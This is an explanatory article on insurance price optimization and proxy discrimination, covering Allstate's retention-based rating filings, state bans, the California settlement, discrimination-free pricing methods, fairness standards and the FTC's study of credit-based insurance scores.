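Moving a dollar from the shopper's bill to the loyal customer's bill gains twice as much retention as it loses, so the best solution moves as many dollars as the limits allow.

Louisiana's regulators asked whether the retention model would give different increases to two customers who differed only in how readily they shopped around. Allstate (2015) accepted that the less price-sensitive customer might get the larger increase, but said both prices would stay between the current and indicated premiums. It also said it checked that customers with identical risks paid the same, but had yet to find two such customers. That isn't surprising, since by Allstate's count its existing Colorado plan allowed more than 6 × 10³² combinations of characteristics for 112,721 policyholders. An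 insurer can hardly break a rule that requires equal prices for equal risks if no two customers count as identical.

In Louisiana, the new model indicated premium increases of 20% to 25% for 10,930 policies. The plan would have raised premiums by less than 5% on 8,383 of those policies and by 15% to 20% on 1,879.

### What the plan would have done in Maryland

Allstate proposed a version of this method in Maryland in 2013. When regulators questioned it, the company supplied the current, indicated and selected premiums for 92,792 policies. The selected premium was what the customer would pay. The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology, found the data in a public database and analyzed them with Consumer Reports in 2020. They removed 70 policies whose zip codes they could not match to census data and found that the rest fell into three groups.

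| Proposed change | Share of policies | Change the new model indicated | Change Allstate proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease or none | 52.5% | Median cut of $150.04 | Median cut of $1.92, never above 0.5% |
| Small increase | 45.5% | Median rise of 21.8% | Up to about 5% |
| Large increase | 2.0% | Usually $381 or more | 9.5% to 20% |

To find out what separated the groups, the reporters trained a decision tree, which sorts records by a series of yes-or-no questions. They used 80% of the policies for training and the rest for testing. The tree put 99.69% of the test policies in the right group. That figure slightly overstates how well the tree did, because most increases could be told from decreases by checking whether the indicated premium was above the current one. Telling large increases from small ones was harder, but the tree identified 356 of the 366 large increases and labeled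 only seven small ones as large.

The size of a customer's increase depended mostly on how much the customer already paid. The Markup found that customers who paid more than $1,883.97 for six months and were due a rise of at least $381 faced increases of up to 20%. Those who paid less faced about 5%, however large the increase they were due. For example, two 32-year-old men in Prince George's County were each due an increase of just under 22%. The one paying $814.48 would have paid $39.17 more, while the one paying $2,617.42 would have paid $522.45 more.

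The reporters called the result a "suckers list" of big spenders whom Allstate expected to put up with higher prices. Current premium was one of the inputs to the retention model, but the pattern could arise even if big spenders were no more loyal than anyone else. An insurer that wants to collect a certain sum while losing as few customers as possible does best by raising the largest premiums. A 20% increase brings in $600 from someone who pays $3,000 and only $160 from someone who pays $800, and either increase puts one customer at risk.

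The cap on decreases affected far more people. One customer was paying $6,149.75 when the new model indicated $1,795.52, and Allstate proposed a cut of $5.83. Across Maryland, customers would have missed more than $10.5 million in discounts in the first six months. An insurer with a retention objective has little reason to grant such discounts, because customers who don't know they are overpaying are unlikely to leave over an unchanged premium. The Markup reports that Allstate would not have had to tell them.

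Older customers missed out most often. Policies whose oldest driver was 63 or over made up about 19% of the total but 26% of those due a discount. This group was due a median discount of $163.79 and was offered a median of $1.64. The half-percent cap applied at every age, but older drivers lost more because more of them were already overpaying. Large increases fell disproportionately on men, people aged 41 to 62 and zip codes where at least 75% of residents were "nonwhite". The filing did not record customers' own race.

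Allstate did not dispute any specific part of the statistics. It told the reporters that the proposal aimed to "minimize customer disruption and provide competitive prices", and called their account "inaccurate and misleading" because it was "based on a rating plan that was never used". No Maryland customer overpaid because of this plan, so the $10.5 million is a projection. The filing is still good evidence of how the method would have worked in Maryland, since the prices are Allstate's own. It is weaker evidence about other states, because Allstate varied its models by state.

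Allstate has also defended the method elsewhere as revenue neutral, meaning that increases and decreases cancel out. Under the Maryland proposal, however, its existing customers would together have paid more. The discounts averaged $2.46 across about 48,700 policies, or some $120,000 in total, while the large increases alone would have raised at least $328,000. The filing may have included a general rate increase, which could explain the difference.

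### Disapproved, then withdrawn

Accounts of what happened to the filing differ, partly because of its label in Maryland's database. Allstate submitted the plan in 2013. When it answered further questions in January 2014, it described the selected premium as the result of an "iterative process" constrained by "policyholder disruption and business considerations", but it also attached a list of the variables in its retention models. In May 2014 the regulator Geoffrey Cabin wrote to Allstate that the plan failed to limit increases equally for customers with similar risks and that the filing was disapproved.

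The database nevertheless lists the filing as withdrawn. A spokesman for the Maryland Insurance Administration, the state's regulator, told The Markup that Allstate withdrew the plan only after the agency had emailed the letter rejecting it. *Allstate Rate Filing Decision Letters*, a public records request by the reporter Aaron Sankin (2019), gives the letter's date as May 21, but a footnote to the published analysis gives May 24. The agency at first told Sankin that it did not have the letter.

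In February 2015, Louisiana's regulators asked Allstate which states had disapproved the new cost model and rating method. Allstate replied that none had, and listed Maryland among the states where it had withdrawn a filing. The answer matched the database but omitted the information a regulator reviewing the same plan would most want.

The Florida Office of Insurance Regulation (2014) also objected, telling Allstate that it had not adequately supported the retention model behind its selected premiums. By March 2016, according to Allstate, 19 states had accepted its filings as submitted, seven had asked for revisions, and the company had withdrawn filings in seven more.

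New Mexico approved the filing without reviewing it, and officials there later said they had no idea whether it used a retention model. Rich Piazza, Louisiana's chief insurance actuary, told The Markup that insurers are not dishonest about their models but volunteer little unless a regulator asks "the right set of questions". Retention was therefore a hidden optimization target for customers and some regulators, but not for regulators who had asked about it.

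Even the rating table revealed little, because it assigned each factor using what look like ordinary measures of risk: territory, the oldest driver's birthdate and sex, and years with a previous insurer. Allstate told Colorado that it had chosen these variables somewhat arbitrarily, because together they could identify almost any individual policy.

### Why Maryland banned the practice

Five months after rejecting Allstate's plan, Maryland became the first state to declare price optimization illegal. The regulator issued the order, Bulletin 14-23, on October 31, 2014, and Insurance Journal's *Maryland Insurers Using ‘Price Optimization’ Ordered to File Corrective Action Plan* (2014) quotes much of it. The bulletin defines price optimization as varying rates for reasons other than the risk of loss, such as a customer's likelihood of renewing or willingness to pay more.

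Maryland law forbids unfair discrimination in insurance rates, which the state's highest court defined in 1997 as treating members of the same class differently for reasons other than actuarial risk. The legal argument is that price optimization breaks this law because it can give two people with the same risk different premiums. Insurers had until January 1, 2015 to tell the regulator where they were using it and how they would stop.

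In one of the bulletin's examples, a developer of optimization software said that it considered, among other things, whether a customer had ever complained. Complaining suggests that a customer is dissatisfied and might leave over a price increase, so a customer who had complained would get a lower premium than one with the same risk who had not.

It is harder to say who would pay more in general. Consumer groups argue that poorer people have fewer options and shop around less, but the surveys that NAIC collected conflict on how much they shop around. In one, 68% of people earning under $35,000 had compared prices when they last bought car insurance, against 61% of those earning over $100,000. In another, 21% of households with incomes under $20,000 had shopped around in the past year, against 26% of those with $100,000 or more. The first survey covered people's last purchase, so it may have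 missed how often they look. Maryland objects to any difference in price that risk doesn't explain, so its argument doesn't depend on which group would pay more.

*Price Optimization and Insurance* (Insurance Journal, 2026) counts at least 18 states, plus the District of Columbia, that have expressly banned price optimization. These bans don't require premiums to depend on claims alone. The article notes that two customers with the same risk may cost an insurer different amounts to serve, and that charging for the difference is fair. A few states see no problem with retention models. An Arkansas official told The Markup that state law bans grouping customers by race, color, creed or national origin, and so would not prohibit a retention model.

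### The California case

In California, the dispute was about discounts. Andrea Stevenson, an Allstate customer for more than 25 years, sued the company in 2015, alleging that it had used price optimization to inflate premiums. Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, requires car insurers to base premiums mainly on driving record, mileage and driving experience. Insurers can use other factors only if the state approves them and they are substantially related to risk. The federal court asked the state's insurance commissioner to investigate.

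Two actuaries gave written testimony against Allstate in October 2021. Edward Cimini Jr., who worked for the California Department of Insurance, said that Allstate gave smaller discounts than costs justified to drivers with more than 39 years of experience, a group he considered unlikely to shop around, according to The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 billion*. Allan Schwartz worked for Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that had joined the state's investigation. He estimated that Allstate overcharged customers who qualified for a safe-driver discount or held several policies by about $1.03 billion from 2012 to 2021, according to the group's *Case Update*.

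Allstate denied that it had ever used price optimization in California. It said it did not consider any person's or group's willingness to pay more, and pointed out that the Department of Insurance had approved the plan in 2011. The approval shows that Allstate had submitted its discounts for review, but discounts can look reasonable in a filing that doesn't explain how the insurer chose them. Cimini had based his opinion partly on internal documents and employees' depositions.

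Allstate settled for $25 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the federal court approved the settlement in May 2024. Tycko & Zavareei's *Federal Court Approves $25 Million Class Action Settlement Regarding Allstate Auto Insurance* (2024), a notice from a law firm that represented the customers, puts the number of policyholders at more than 1.2 million. That works out to less than $21 each, and the total is about 2.4% of the alleged overcharge. Allstate also filed a new California plan without price optimization and agreed not to use it for personal car insurance there in the future. The settlement ended the proceedings in both the court and the Department of Insurance before either side's claims were fully tested, so the $1 billion overcharge remains an allegation.

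### Is this just ordinary smoothing?

Insurers can reasonably argue that adjusting prices for business reasons is nothing new. NAMIC's *Price Optimization*, a statement from an insurers' trade association, notes that companies have long smoothed or capped price changes, and that regulators have generally allowed this within a justified range. Cost models produce only estimates. Allstate told Colorado that insurers might soon replace these models every one to three years, so a customer charged the full indicated premium each time could see prices swing back and forth.

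The older method of smoothing also had flaws. It moved each rating factor part of the way toward its new value, and the partial changes could combine to move a premium in the wrong direction. In a hypothetical example from Allstate, a customer paying $280 should have been paying $304, but the adjusted factors lowered the premium to $273. Complementary Group Rating avoids this by keeping each price between the current and indicated premiums. The NAIC accepts that a rate in that range can be legitimate if the insurer has reasonable grounds for it, consistent with expected costs.

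However, NAIC describes capping as a short-term measure, after which customers pay the full approved premium, usually within three renewals. Colorado's regulators asked Allstate how customers would ever reach the indicated premium if it was more than double their current one and their price hadn't changed. Allstate replied that its process didn't require them to reach it within any period, but showed that average prices in Colorado had moved closer to the indicated ones with its latest update. In Maryland, even with the maximum cut of half a percent every six months, the customer who was paying $6,149.75 would have needed more than 120 years to reach $1,795.52.

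Allstate also argued that keeping customers saves everyone money, because renewing a policy costs less than finding a new customer. In an example it gave Louisiana, expenses take 15% of a new customer's premium and 5% of a renewing customer's. If the share of renewing customers rises from 90% to 92%, average expenses fall from 6.0% to 5.8% of premium, which saves $1.60 on an $800 policy. The saving is real, but it can't explain why one customer should get a 20% increase and another 5%. Allstate said it did not vary its expense costs by customer segment in Louisiana. If it had, loyal customers would presumably have been cheaper to serve and should have paid less.

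The NAIC's final recommendations treated retention adjustments as unfair discrimination if an insurer made them at the individual level. The American Academy of Actuaries (2015) raised a better objection, that retention decisions normally rest on price elasticity anyway and that even a uniform rule for a group can be said to apply to individuals. The Academy is right that group size is a poor test of unfair discrimination. A small discount withheld from every driver with 40 years of experience could cost customers more in total than a personalized increase for a few.

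Insurance Journal's *Maine Issues Bulletin Prohibiting Use of Price Optimization* (2015) reports that Maine allowed capping if insurers applied it on a group basis. The state also allowed very detailed pricing if the classifications reflected risk of loss and not willingness to pay. An insurer can follow these rules and still protect customers from sudden increases. When some states objected to Allstate's plan, the company removed the retention models and moved rates uniformly toward the indicated level.

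## How can a model discriminate by a characteristic it never sees?

Bans on price optimization still let insurers vary premiums with the risk of loss. But a rating factor may predict losses only because it correlates with a characteristic the law bars the insurer from using, such as a customer's race or sex. The insurer can then delete that characteristic from its data and still unknowingly base premiums on it through the rating factor.

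Suppose an insurer has two groups of customers of equal size. Each member of Group A costs $600 a year to insure, and each member of Group B costs $400. Group A makes up 80% of the customers in the city and 20% of those in the countryside. Location itself doesn't affect cost, so a customer who moves costs the same to insure as before.

The law forbids the insurer from pricing by group, so the insurer removes the group column from its data and fits its model to location alone. City customers cost an average of 0.8 × $600 + 0.2 × $400 = $560 a year, and rural customers cost 0.2 × $600 + 0.8 × $400 = $440, so the insurer charges those amounts as premiums. Both averages are correct, but city customers pay $120 a year more even though living in the city doesn't cause claims.

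Members of Group A now pay $536 on average and members of Group B pay $464, so more than a third of the original $200 gap remains. A Group B customer in the city costs the insurer $400 but pays $560, while a Group A customer in the country costs $600 but pays $440. Removing group membership from the model has hurt people in the cheaper group who live among members of the more expensive one.

### What makes a factor a proxy

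*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) defines proxy discrimination by two conditions. A practice that looks neutral must burden a protected group more than others, and that unequal effect must be at least part of why the practice is useful to the firm. Location meets both conditions here. If group membership is put back into the model as a check, location no longer predicts anything.

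Prince and Schwarcz give the example of a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns to make testing for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers, more available to African Americans. They argue that the insurer would almost certainly be using membership as a proxy for genetic information, because membership would probably stop predicting claims in a model that accounted for genetic risk. Membership would probably not be a proxy for race, even if Black customers bore most of the extra cost, because it would predict claims just as well after accounting for race.

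The effect on Black customers in that example is disparate impact, which means a neutral practice harms one group more than another, whatever the reason. In direct discrimination, the insurer uses the protected characteristic itself to set the price. US law also treats the deliberate use of proxies as intentional discrimination. The classic case is redlining, in which banks and insurers refused to serve mostly Black neighborhoods.

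Where US law recognizes disparate impact claims, as it does in employment, a firm can defend the challenged practice as a business necessity unless a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. Prince and Schwarcz note that state insurance laws generally don't recognize these claims.

It can be hard to tell which kind of effect a real factor has. Critics often say that credit scores stand in for race or income in car and home insurance. Prince and Schwarcz find this plausible but not well supported, and say much of the evidence suggests that credit scores predict claims because they reflect how careful people are. Even if so, using them would have a disparate impact on low-income and minority customers, who tend to have lower scores.

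### Why removing the obvious proxies may not help

Prince and Schwarcz argue that proxy discrimination by AI is close to inevitable when the law bans a "directly predictive" trait, meaning one that predicts outcomes in a way no available lawful data can capture more directly. Training favors whatever reduces a model's prediction error. If the insurer withholds a trait that affects claims, the model can reduce the resulting error by using any input correlated with that trait. If the insurer also removes the best-known substitute, such as zip code, the model can still use weaker substitutes or combinations of them.

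Prince's (2020) slides for state insurance legislators, *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, use shopping at a men's clothing store as an example. A car insurer's model could use such purchases to predict claims because they reveal a driver's sex. Nobody at the insurer would have to intend this or even notice it.

More data can make the problem better or worse, depending on why the trait predicts claims. Enough repeats of a certain DNA sequence in the Huntington's gene cause the disease in practically everyone who has them, and no lifestyle data would predict it better. Any hint of a person's genetic results, such as visits to a support group's website, would therefore make a model without those results more accurate. Sex predicts young drivers' claims partly because girls tend to drive more carefully, and insurers have found care hard to measure. Devices that record sudden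 stops measure it more directly, so clues about sex improve a model's predictions less when it has that data.

In *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) simulated 100,000 health insurance customers. Only women aged 20 to 40 could have childbirth costs, and 80% of smokers were women. A neural network trained with each customer's sex in the data correctly ignored smoking when it predicted childbirth costs. When the researchers left out sex and trained the network again, it predicted higher childbirth costs for smokers.

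A more powerful model can widen differences between groups. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2026) compared ordinary GLMs with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. XGBoost predicted claims more accurately but increased the disparities the paper measured. This fits Prince and Schwarcz's argument, although a model can also widen the gap between groups by measuring real differences in risk better.

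Even when proxy discrimination is inevitable, its effect on prices can be small. It requires the permitted data to contain information about the trait, and the trait to affect expected costs among customers who are otherwise alike. If either relationship is weak, the effect will be small, however sophisticated the model.

### Three ways to calculate the price

Lindholm and colleagues expressed the problem as a formula. Let Y be a customer's claims, X the permitted factors and D the protected characteristic. E[Y | X] is the expected claims of customers with factors X.

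The best-estimate price uses everything:

μ(X, D) = E[Y | X, D].

The unawareness price simply omits the protected characteristic:

μ(X) = E[Y | X] = Σ μ(X, d) · P(d | X).

The sum runs over the groups d, and P(d | X) is the share of group d among customers with factors X. The insurer never looks up a customer's group, but X acts as a proxy for it through P(d | X), because the price is an average weighted by how likely the customer is to belong to each group.

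The discrimination-free price replaces those weights with fixed ones, P*(d), that are the same for everybody:

h*(X) = Σ μ(X, d) · P*(d).

The usual choice for P*(d) is each group's share of all customers. In the example, that gives 0.5 × $600 + 0.5 × $400 = $500 in both places.

| Price | City | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate | $600 for A, $400 for B | $600 for A, $400 for B |
| Unawareness | $560 | $440 |
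| Discrimination-free | $500 | $500 |

In practice, the insurer fits a model that includes the protected characteristic. To quote a price, it predicts what the customer would cost as a member of each group, then averages the predictions using the fixed weights. The insurer needs to know people's groups to build the model, but not to quote a price to a new customer.

The method keeps factors correlated with the protected characteristic if they also affect costs in their own right. Diabetes, for instance, raises medical costs and is also more common in some ethnic groups. The insurer can still charge for the added medical costs without using diabetes as a proxy for ethnicity.

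Lindholm and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures for smoking. In their example, women have more claims than men and make up 85% of smokers but only 30% of non-smokers. If the insurer ignores sex, it expects 0.229 claims a year from a smoker and 0.176 from a non-smoker, a difference of 30%. The discrimination-free figures are 0.200 and 0.184, a difference of about 9%. Most of the apparent effect of smoking came from the higher share of women among smokers. If most smokers had been men, leaving out sex would have hidden part of the effect of smoking, and the correction would have raised smokers' prices.

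The new prices may not add up to the right total. In the smoking example they cover 110.77 expected claims, but customers made 112. Lindholm and colleagues fix this by raising the weight on women from 44.8%, their share of customers, to 48.3%. An insurer could instead raise every price by the same percentage.

Under certain assumptions about cause and effect, the discrimination-free price for the city is what the average customer would cost if the insurer could move its whole customer base there. The formula can't always give a price. If a factor records that someone attended a girls' college, the data contain no men with that value, so the insurer has no basis for predicting what such a man would cost.

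Lim, Xu and Zhou (2026), in *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance*, extend the method to policies that can last for decades. A premium for long-term care insurance depends on how quickly people move between being healthy, disabled and dead, so Lim and colleagues apply the averaging to each rate before calculating the premium.

### Does a fair price have to be an equal price?

In the example, the two groups also pay the same amount on average under the discrimination-free price, but that is a coincidence. Their averages would differ if location affected claims, for example if city traffic added $100 to every city customer's claims, whatever their group.

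| Pricing rule | City | Country | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate | $700 for A, $500 for B | $600 for A, $400 for B | $680 | $420 |
| Unawareness | $660 | $440 | $616 | $484 |
| Discrimination-free | $600 | $500 | $580 | $520 |
| One price for all | $550 | $550 | $550 | $550 |

The discrimination-free prices differ by exactly the $100 that traffic adds. Group A still pays $60 more on average because more of its members live in the city. This is disparate impact without proxy discrimination, and the insurer could defend it by citing the traffic.

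Demographic parity is a stricter standard that requires equal average prices:

E[price | A] = E[price | B].

Only the single price of $550 meets it here, and rural customers then pay $50 more than the discrimination-free price to help cover the cost of city traffic. Some countries accept that kind of subsidy. Boonen and colleagues cite Ireland's private health insurance, where everyone in a plan pays the same premium regardless of health.

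Conditional demographic parity allows for accepted risk factors, written Xₚ:

E[price | Xₚ, A] = E[price | Xₚ, B].

The result depends heavily on which factors the regulator accepts. If it accepts location, the unawareness prices of $660 and $440 pass, because both groups pay the same within each place. If it accepts no factors, the standard becomes demographic parity and those prices fail. If it accepts every factor the insurer uses, any model that omits the protected characteristic will pass. Boonen and colleagues sensibly say that an accepted factor must not itself be a proxy, so someone has to decide whether each factor is a proxy before applying the test.

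Other definitions compare individuals. Under counterfactual fairness, a woman's premium should be the same as if she had been a man, and testing this requires a theory of what else about her would have been different. Fairness through awareness means charging similar customers similar prices, so someone has to decide what counts as similar.

An insurer that meets one of these standards may still fail others. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *What is fair?*, proved that avoiding proxy discrimination can conflict with group standards such as demographic parity. They also found that adjusting the data or the prices to satisfy a group standard can leave it unclear whether proxy discrimination remains.

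### The objections from actuaries

The discrimination-free price is less accurate than the unawareness price it replaces. In the original example, where location has no effect, the unawareness price has a root-mean-square error of $80 relative to customers' expected costs, while the flat $500 price has an error of $100. The unawareness price is by definition the most accurate one possible without the protected characteristic, so replacing it with a different price must reduce accuracy.

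UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework* reports modeling by Fei Huang, an actuarial researcher at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), in which a drop in accuracy of less than 1% could lower an insurer's profit by 3% to more than 4%. Lindholm and colleagues respond that the insurer can keep using the full model to estimate its total claims and manage its risks, and use the discrimination-free formula only to divide the total cost among customers. The insurer would then still collect enough overall if every customer stayed, but it might not if some left because their share had gone up.

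That is adverse selection, in which people who cost the insurer less than they pay drop out and leave it with the rest. If half of Group B refused to pay $500, the average cost of the remaining customers would rise to $533. The insurer would have to raise its price, and more of Group B might leave.

Competition can make this worse. If one insurer charges $500 everywhere while a rival charges $560 in the city and $440 in the country, rural customers will go to the rival and city customers will come to the first insurer, which will lose $60 on each of them. An insurer could therefore lose money by being the only one to adopt the discrimination-free price, even if the same rule would work if every insurer followed it.

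How much this matters depends on how readily people switch insurers or go without cover. Actuaries Digital's *Anti-discrimination insurance pricing* (2022) describes work by Huang and Xi Xin that found only limited adverse selection from fairer models in French car insurance data. Drivers generally have to buy car insurance, so the result may not apply to optional cover. Lindholm and colleagues leave the question open.

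Privacy is a more practical difficulty, because an insurer can't remove the influence of a characteristic it has never recorded. Boonen and colleagues say that the European Union's ban on pricing by sex led many insurers to stop recording customers' sex. Customers may resent being asked about their religion or sexual orientation, and some will lie. Prince and Schwarcz nevertheless suggest that lawmakers should allow, and perhaps require, insurers to collect such data, since otherwise neither insurers nor regulators can test for proxies.

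Insurers may not need to know any one person's answer. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) adapts the method to data that hide individuals' true characteristics. A simple way to hide them is to reverse a quarter of the answers at random before the insurer receives the data. In the example, 65% of city customers would then appear to belong to Group A. The insurer knows how often answers are reversed, so it can work out that the true share is 80%, but it can't be sure about any particular customer. This protection makes the estimates noisier, which will matter most for small groups.

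The deepest objection is that any factor that predicts claims is fair. *Premium Justice*, a law review article, defends this view on egalitarian grounds. It describes the dispute as being over whether insurance should equalize the premiums people pay or the benefit they get from being insured. At a flat $500 premium, someone who expects $600 of claims gets a much better deal than someone who expects $400.

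Prince and Schwarcz reply that some laws ban the use of a characteristic even though it predicts costs. Such laws aim to prevent an outcome, so it makes little difference whether the insurer causes it directly or through a proxy. For example, people may avoid testing for a dangerous gene if those who test positive pay more, and some women may not report domestic abuse if reporting it makes life insurance harder to buy.

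The argument from equal benefit also supports the best-estimate price much better than the unawareness price. Under that argument, the insurer would openly charge Group A $600 and Group B $400. The argument does little to justify charging the Group B customer in the city $160 more than he costs. Lindholm and colleagues take no position on which characteristics the law should protect, and their formula can only be used to work out what follows once a legislature has chosen.

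### How large are the effects in real data?

*Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination* (Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu, 2026) introduces a way to split a price difference into a direct part and a proxy part, by calculating a price from the costs of one type of customer and the group membership of another. In the example with city traffic, the unawareness price rises from $440 to $660 when a customer moves from the country to the city. If the insurer used city costs but kept the rural mix of groups, the price would be 0.2 × $700 + 0.8 × $500 = $540. The direct part of the increase is therefore $100, which comes from traffic, and the proxy part is $120, which comes from the inference about the customer's group.

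For a factor that varies smoothly, such as age, and a characteristic with two values, the proxy effect is

(change in the probability of belonging to the group) × (difference in expected cost between the groups).

It is zero if either term is zero. Abootalebi and colleagues applied this to a set of car insurance policies, with sex as the protected characteristic. Each additional year of age lowered the odds that a driver was a woman by only about 1%, so age was a weak predictor of sex. They found weak but systematic proxy effects in this dataset and in a second one.

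That is evidence against assuming that every correlated factor does serious harm. But the researchers deliberately used simple models, and sex may be harder to infer from ordinary rating factors than race is from an address in a segregated city.

The conflict with risk-based pricing would remain even if the measurement were perfect. In *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) study how similar an insurer can make the mix of protected groups across its price classes. Suppose women make up 60% of the customers whose risk justifies a $600 premium and 40% of those whose risk justifies $400. If the insurer charges everyone the premium their risk justifies, the two price classes will have different shares of women. To make the classes more alike, it has to put some $400 customers in with $600 customers and charge them all the same.

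Hansen and colleagues prove that such a threshold always exists when the number of risk prices is finite. Below it, any further reduction in the difference between classes moves some premiums away from risk. They also show that two ways of dividing customers can look equally good on this measure but require very different departures from risk-based prices to achieve the same result for a protected group. An insurer that reports only how similar its classes are therefore reveals little about how far its premiums depart from risk.

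*Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing* (Miao and Pesenti, 2026) proposes prices that don't respond to small changes in the protected characteristic, while keeping expected losses the same for customers with the same permitted factors. This avoids cross-subsidies, but an insurer charging only expected losses would still charge $560 in the city and $440 in the country. The method therefore changes prices only when the insurer also charges for the uncertainty of a loss. With several protected characteristics, there may be no solution, in which case Miao and Pesenti combine separate solutions for each one.

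### A fair cost model can still produce unfair prices

All of these methods adjust the estimate of claims, but customers pay a market price, which may also depend on how likely they are to leave. Suppose the insurer in the original example adopts the discrimination-free cost of $500 for everyone and then sets prices to maximize profit. Its retention model predicts that the chance of renewal falls linearly as the price rises, reaching zero at $900 for city customers and $700 for rural ones. The most profitable prices are halfway between the cost and those limits, at $700 for city customers and $600 for rural ones. Group A then pays $680 on average and Group B pays $620. A gap between the groups has returned because the retention model distinguishes between city and rural customers, even though the cost model no longer does.

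Huang modeled the whole process from predicted claims to the final premium. She concluded that making only the machine-learning stage fair does not guarantee a fair price for the customer, UNSW BusinessThink reports. In an article for the Actuaries Institute, Australia's professional body for actuaries, she writes that two groups charged the same price aren't necessarily getting an equal deal, since one may be cheaper to insure but less likely to shop around.

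In the original example, an insurer that omits the group and charges $560 and $440 earns $64 on the average member of Group B and loses $64 on the average member of Group A. At the discrimination-free price of $500, both amounts rise to $100, so equalizing the prices widens the gap between the groups' markups.

In *Welfare implications of fair and accountable insurance pricing*, Huang and Shimao found the same tension using two French car insurance datasets, with sex as the protected characteristic. Policies that equalized prices removed the price gap but widened the gap in markups. Rules that held insurers accountable for their markups narrowed that gap but reduced profits. The effect of banning price optimization depended on the market. Slides on an earlier version of the work for the Actuaries Institute showed that fairness rules could leave both men and women worse off when there was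 only one insurer, while a ban on price optimization could leave both better off under competition. These results depend on the economic models' assumptions about how customers and insurers would respond.

Applying fairness when choosing prices, rather than earlier, when estimating demand, isn't always better for customers. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan, 2026) studies a seller that estimates demand from two groups and then chooses the most profitable prices. When the groups were similar in size and had paid similar prices in the past, a small push toward equal prices helped customers more if the seller applied it while estimating demand, but a small push toward equal sales helped them more if the seller applied it while choosing prices. Equal prediction error for each group, a common standard in machine learning, had two solutions with opposite effects on customers.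 The model is simple and isn't specific to insurance, but an insurer that equalized errors in its retention model might also be unable to tell from that standard alone whether customers would gain or lose.

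## What have studies and lawsuits found in insurers' deployed models?

To test a real insurer for proxy discrimination, a researcher needs to know what each customer paid, what the customer cost to insure and which protected group the customer belongs to. Few researchers get all three, because insurers rarely record race or ethnicity and keep most of their research on risk private. Researchers who lack cost data can find a price gap but can't tell whether higher risk explains it. If ethnicity isn't recorded, they have to infer it, usually from where people live.

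### Do credit scores stand in for race?

A credit-based insurance score condenses a person's credit history into a number that predicts claims. Companies typically calculate it from late payments, bankruptcies, recent applications for credit, the age of the person's accounts and how close the person is to their credit limits. US insurers started using these scores in the mid-1990s. By 2007 all major car insurers used them in some way, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007). Congress had ordered the study partly to find out whether the scores act as a proxy for race.

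The agency had unusually good data. Five insurers, which together held 27% of the car insurance market, supplied records of policies in force in 2000 and 2001. The records included a commercial credit-based insurance score for the first person named on each policy. For a sample of customers, the agency added race and ethnicity data from the Social Security Administration.

For damage to other people's property, insurers paid out nearly twice as much on the tenth of drivers with the lowest scores as on the tenth with the highest. After the agency accounted for age, driving history and other standard factors, the ratio was still 1.7.

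African Americans and Hispanics were heavily overrepresented among people with low scores, so adding scores to a model of claims raised both groups' predicted costs. To see how much of the increase came from a proxy effect, the agency re-estimated the effect of scores in a model that also included race, ethnicity and neighborhood income. It then used the new estimate to predict costs, leaving out the effects of race, ethnicity and income. This method is close to the discrimination-free price that Lindholm and colleagues proposed 15 years later.

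| Group | Change in predicted claims from using scores | Same change, with the proxy effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans | +10.0% | +8.9% |
| Hispanics | +4.2% | +3.5% |
| Non-Hispanic whites | −1.6% | −1.4% |
| Asians | −4.9% | −4.8% |

The proxy effect was 1.1 percentage points for African American drivers, about a ninth of the total effect, and 0.7 points for Hispanic drivers, a sixth. Most of the burden on both groups was therefore disparate impact. Scores also predicted claims within each group, so they were not only a stand-in for race.

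The proxy effect varied by type of cover. It was absent for damage to other people's property and largest for comprehensive cover, which pays for theft and vandalism. For comprehensive cover, controlling for race, ethnicity and income cut the ratio of claims between the lowest and highest tenths from 1.95 to 1.74. The agency urged caution about that result because its measure of local risk came from accident claims and was a poor guide to theft. Race may therefore have been a proxy for living in neighborhoods with more car theft.

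Like credit scores, the number of years a customer had been with the insurer acted partly as a proxy. It raised African Americans' predicted claims by only 0.4%, but most of that was a proxy effect, since just 0.1% remained after the same correction.

According to a footnote in the study, the insurers paid out 80% of Black customers' premiums in claims and 81% of Hispanic customers', compared with 62% for non-Hispanic white customers. Although Black and Hispanic customers had higher predicted costs, insurers kept a smaller share of their premiums. These figures cover five companies in 2000 and 2001, when the use of scores was still spreading, and may not hold today.

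The Federal Trade Commission could not explain why credit history predicts claims. Starting from 180 credit variables, it also tried and failed to build a score that predicted risk well with smaller differences between groups. When it controlled for race, ethnicity and income while choosing variables, it chose almost the same ones as before. The agency took this as a strong sign that no such score was readily available, though it accepted that one might exist.

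An insurers' group said the FTC's findings should make legislators and regulators "very comfortable" with scoring (Insurance Journal, *FTC Finds Use of Credit Helps Consumers, Insurer Group Says*, 2007). Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center replied that the agency "downplays its own findings about the racial impact" (Consumer Federation of America, 2007). The two sides were answering different questions. The study is equally good evidence that scores were mostly not a proxy for race in this data and that using them raised Black drivers' predicted costs.

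The study measured predicted claims, so it doesn't show how heavily insurers weigh credit when they set prices. *Testimony of Chuck Bell* (Bell, 2025), given to New York legislators, describes a 2015 Consumer Reports investigation based on more than 2 billion price quotes. In New York, a driver with a clean record and poor credit paid an average of $3,162, while a driver with excellent credit and a drunk-driving conviction paid $2,573.

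That comparison has no claims data behind it. Bell also reports that poor credit added $1,759 to the price for a New York driver with a clean record, which implies a price of about $1,403 with excellent credit and about 2.25 times that with poor credit. In the federal study, the lowest tenth of scores had about 1.7 to 2.2 times the claims of the highest tenth, depending on the type of cover. The New York ratio is slightly higher, but "poor" and "excellent" credit may not match those tenths, and the data are more than a decade apart, so the quotes don't establish that insurers charged more for poor credit than it cost them.

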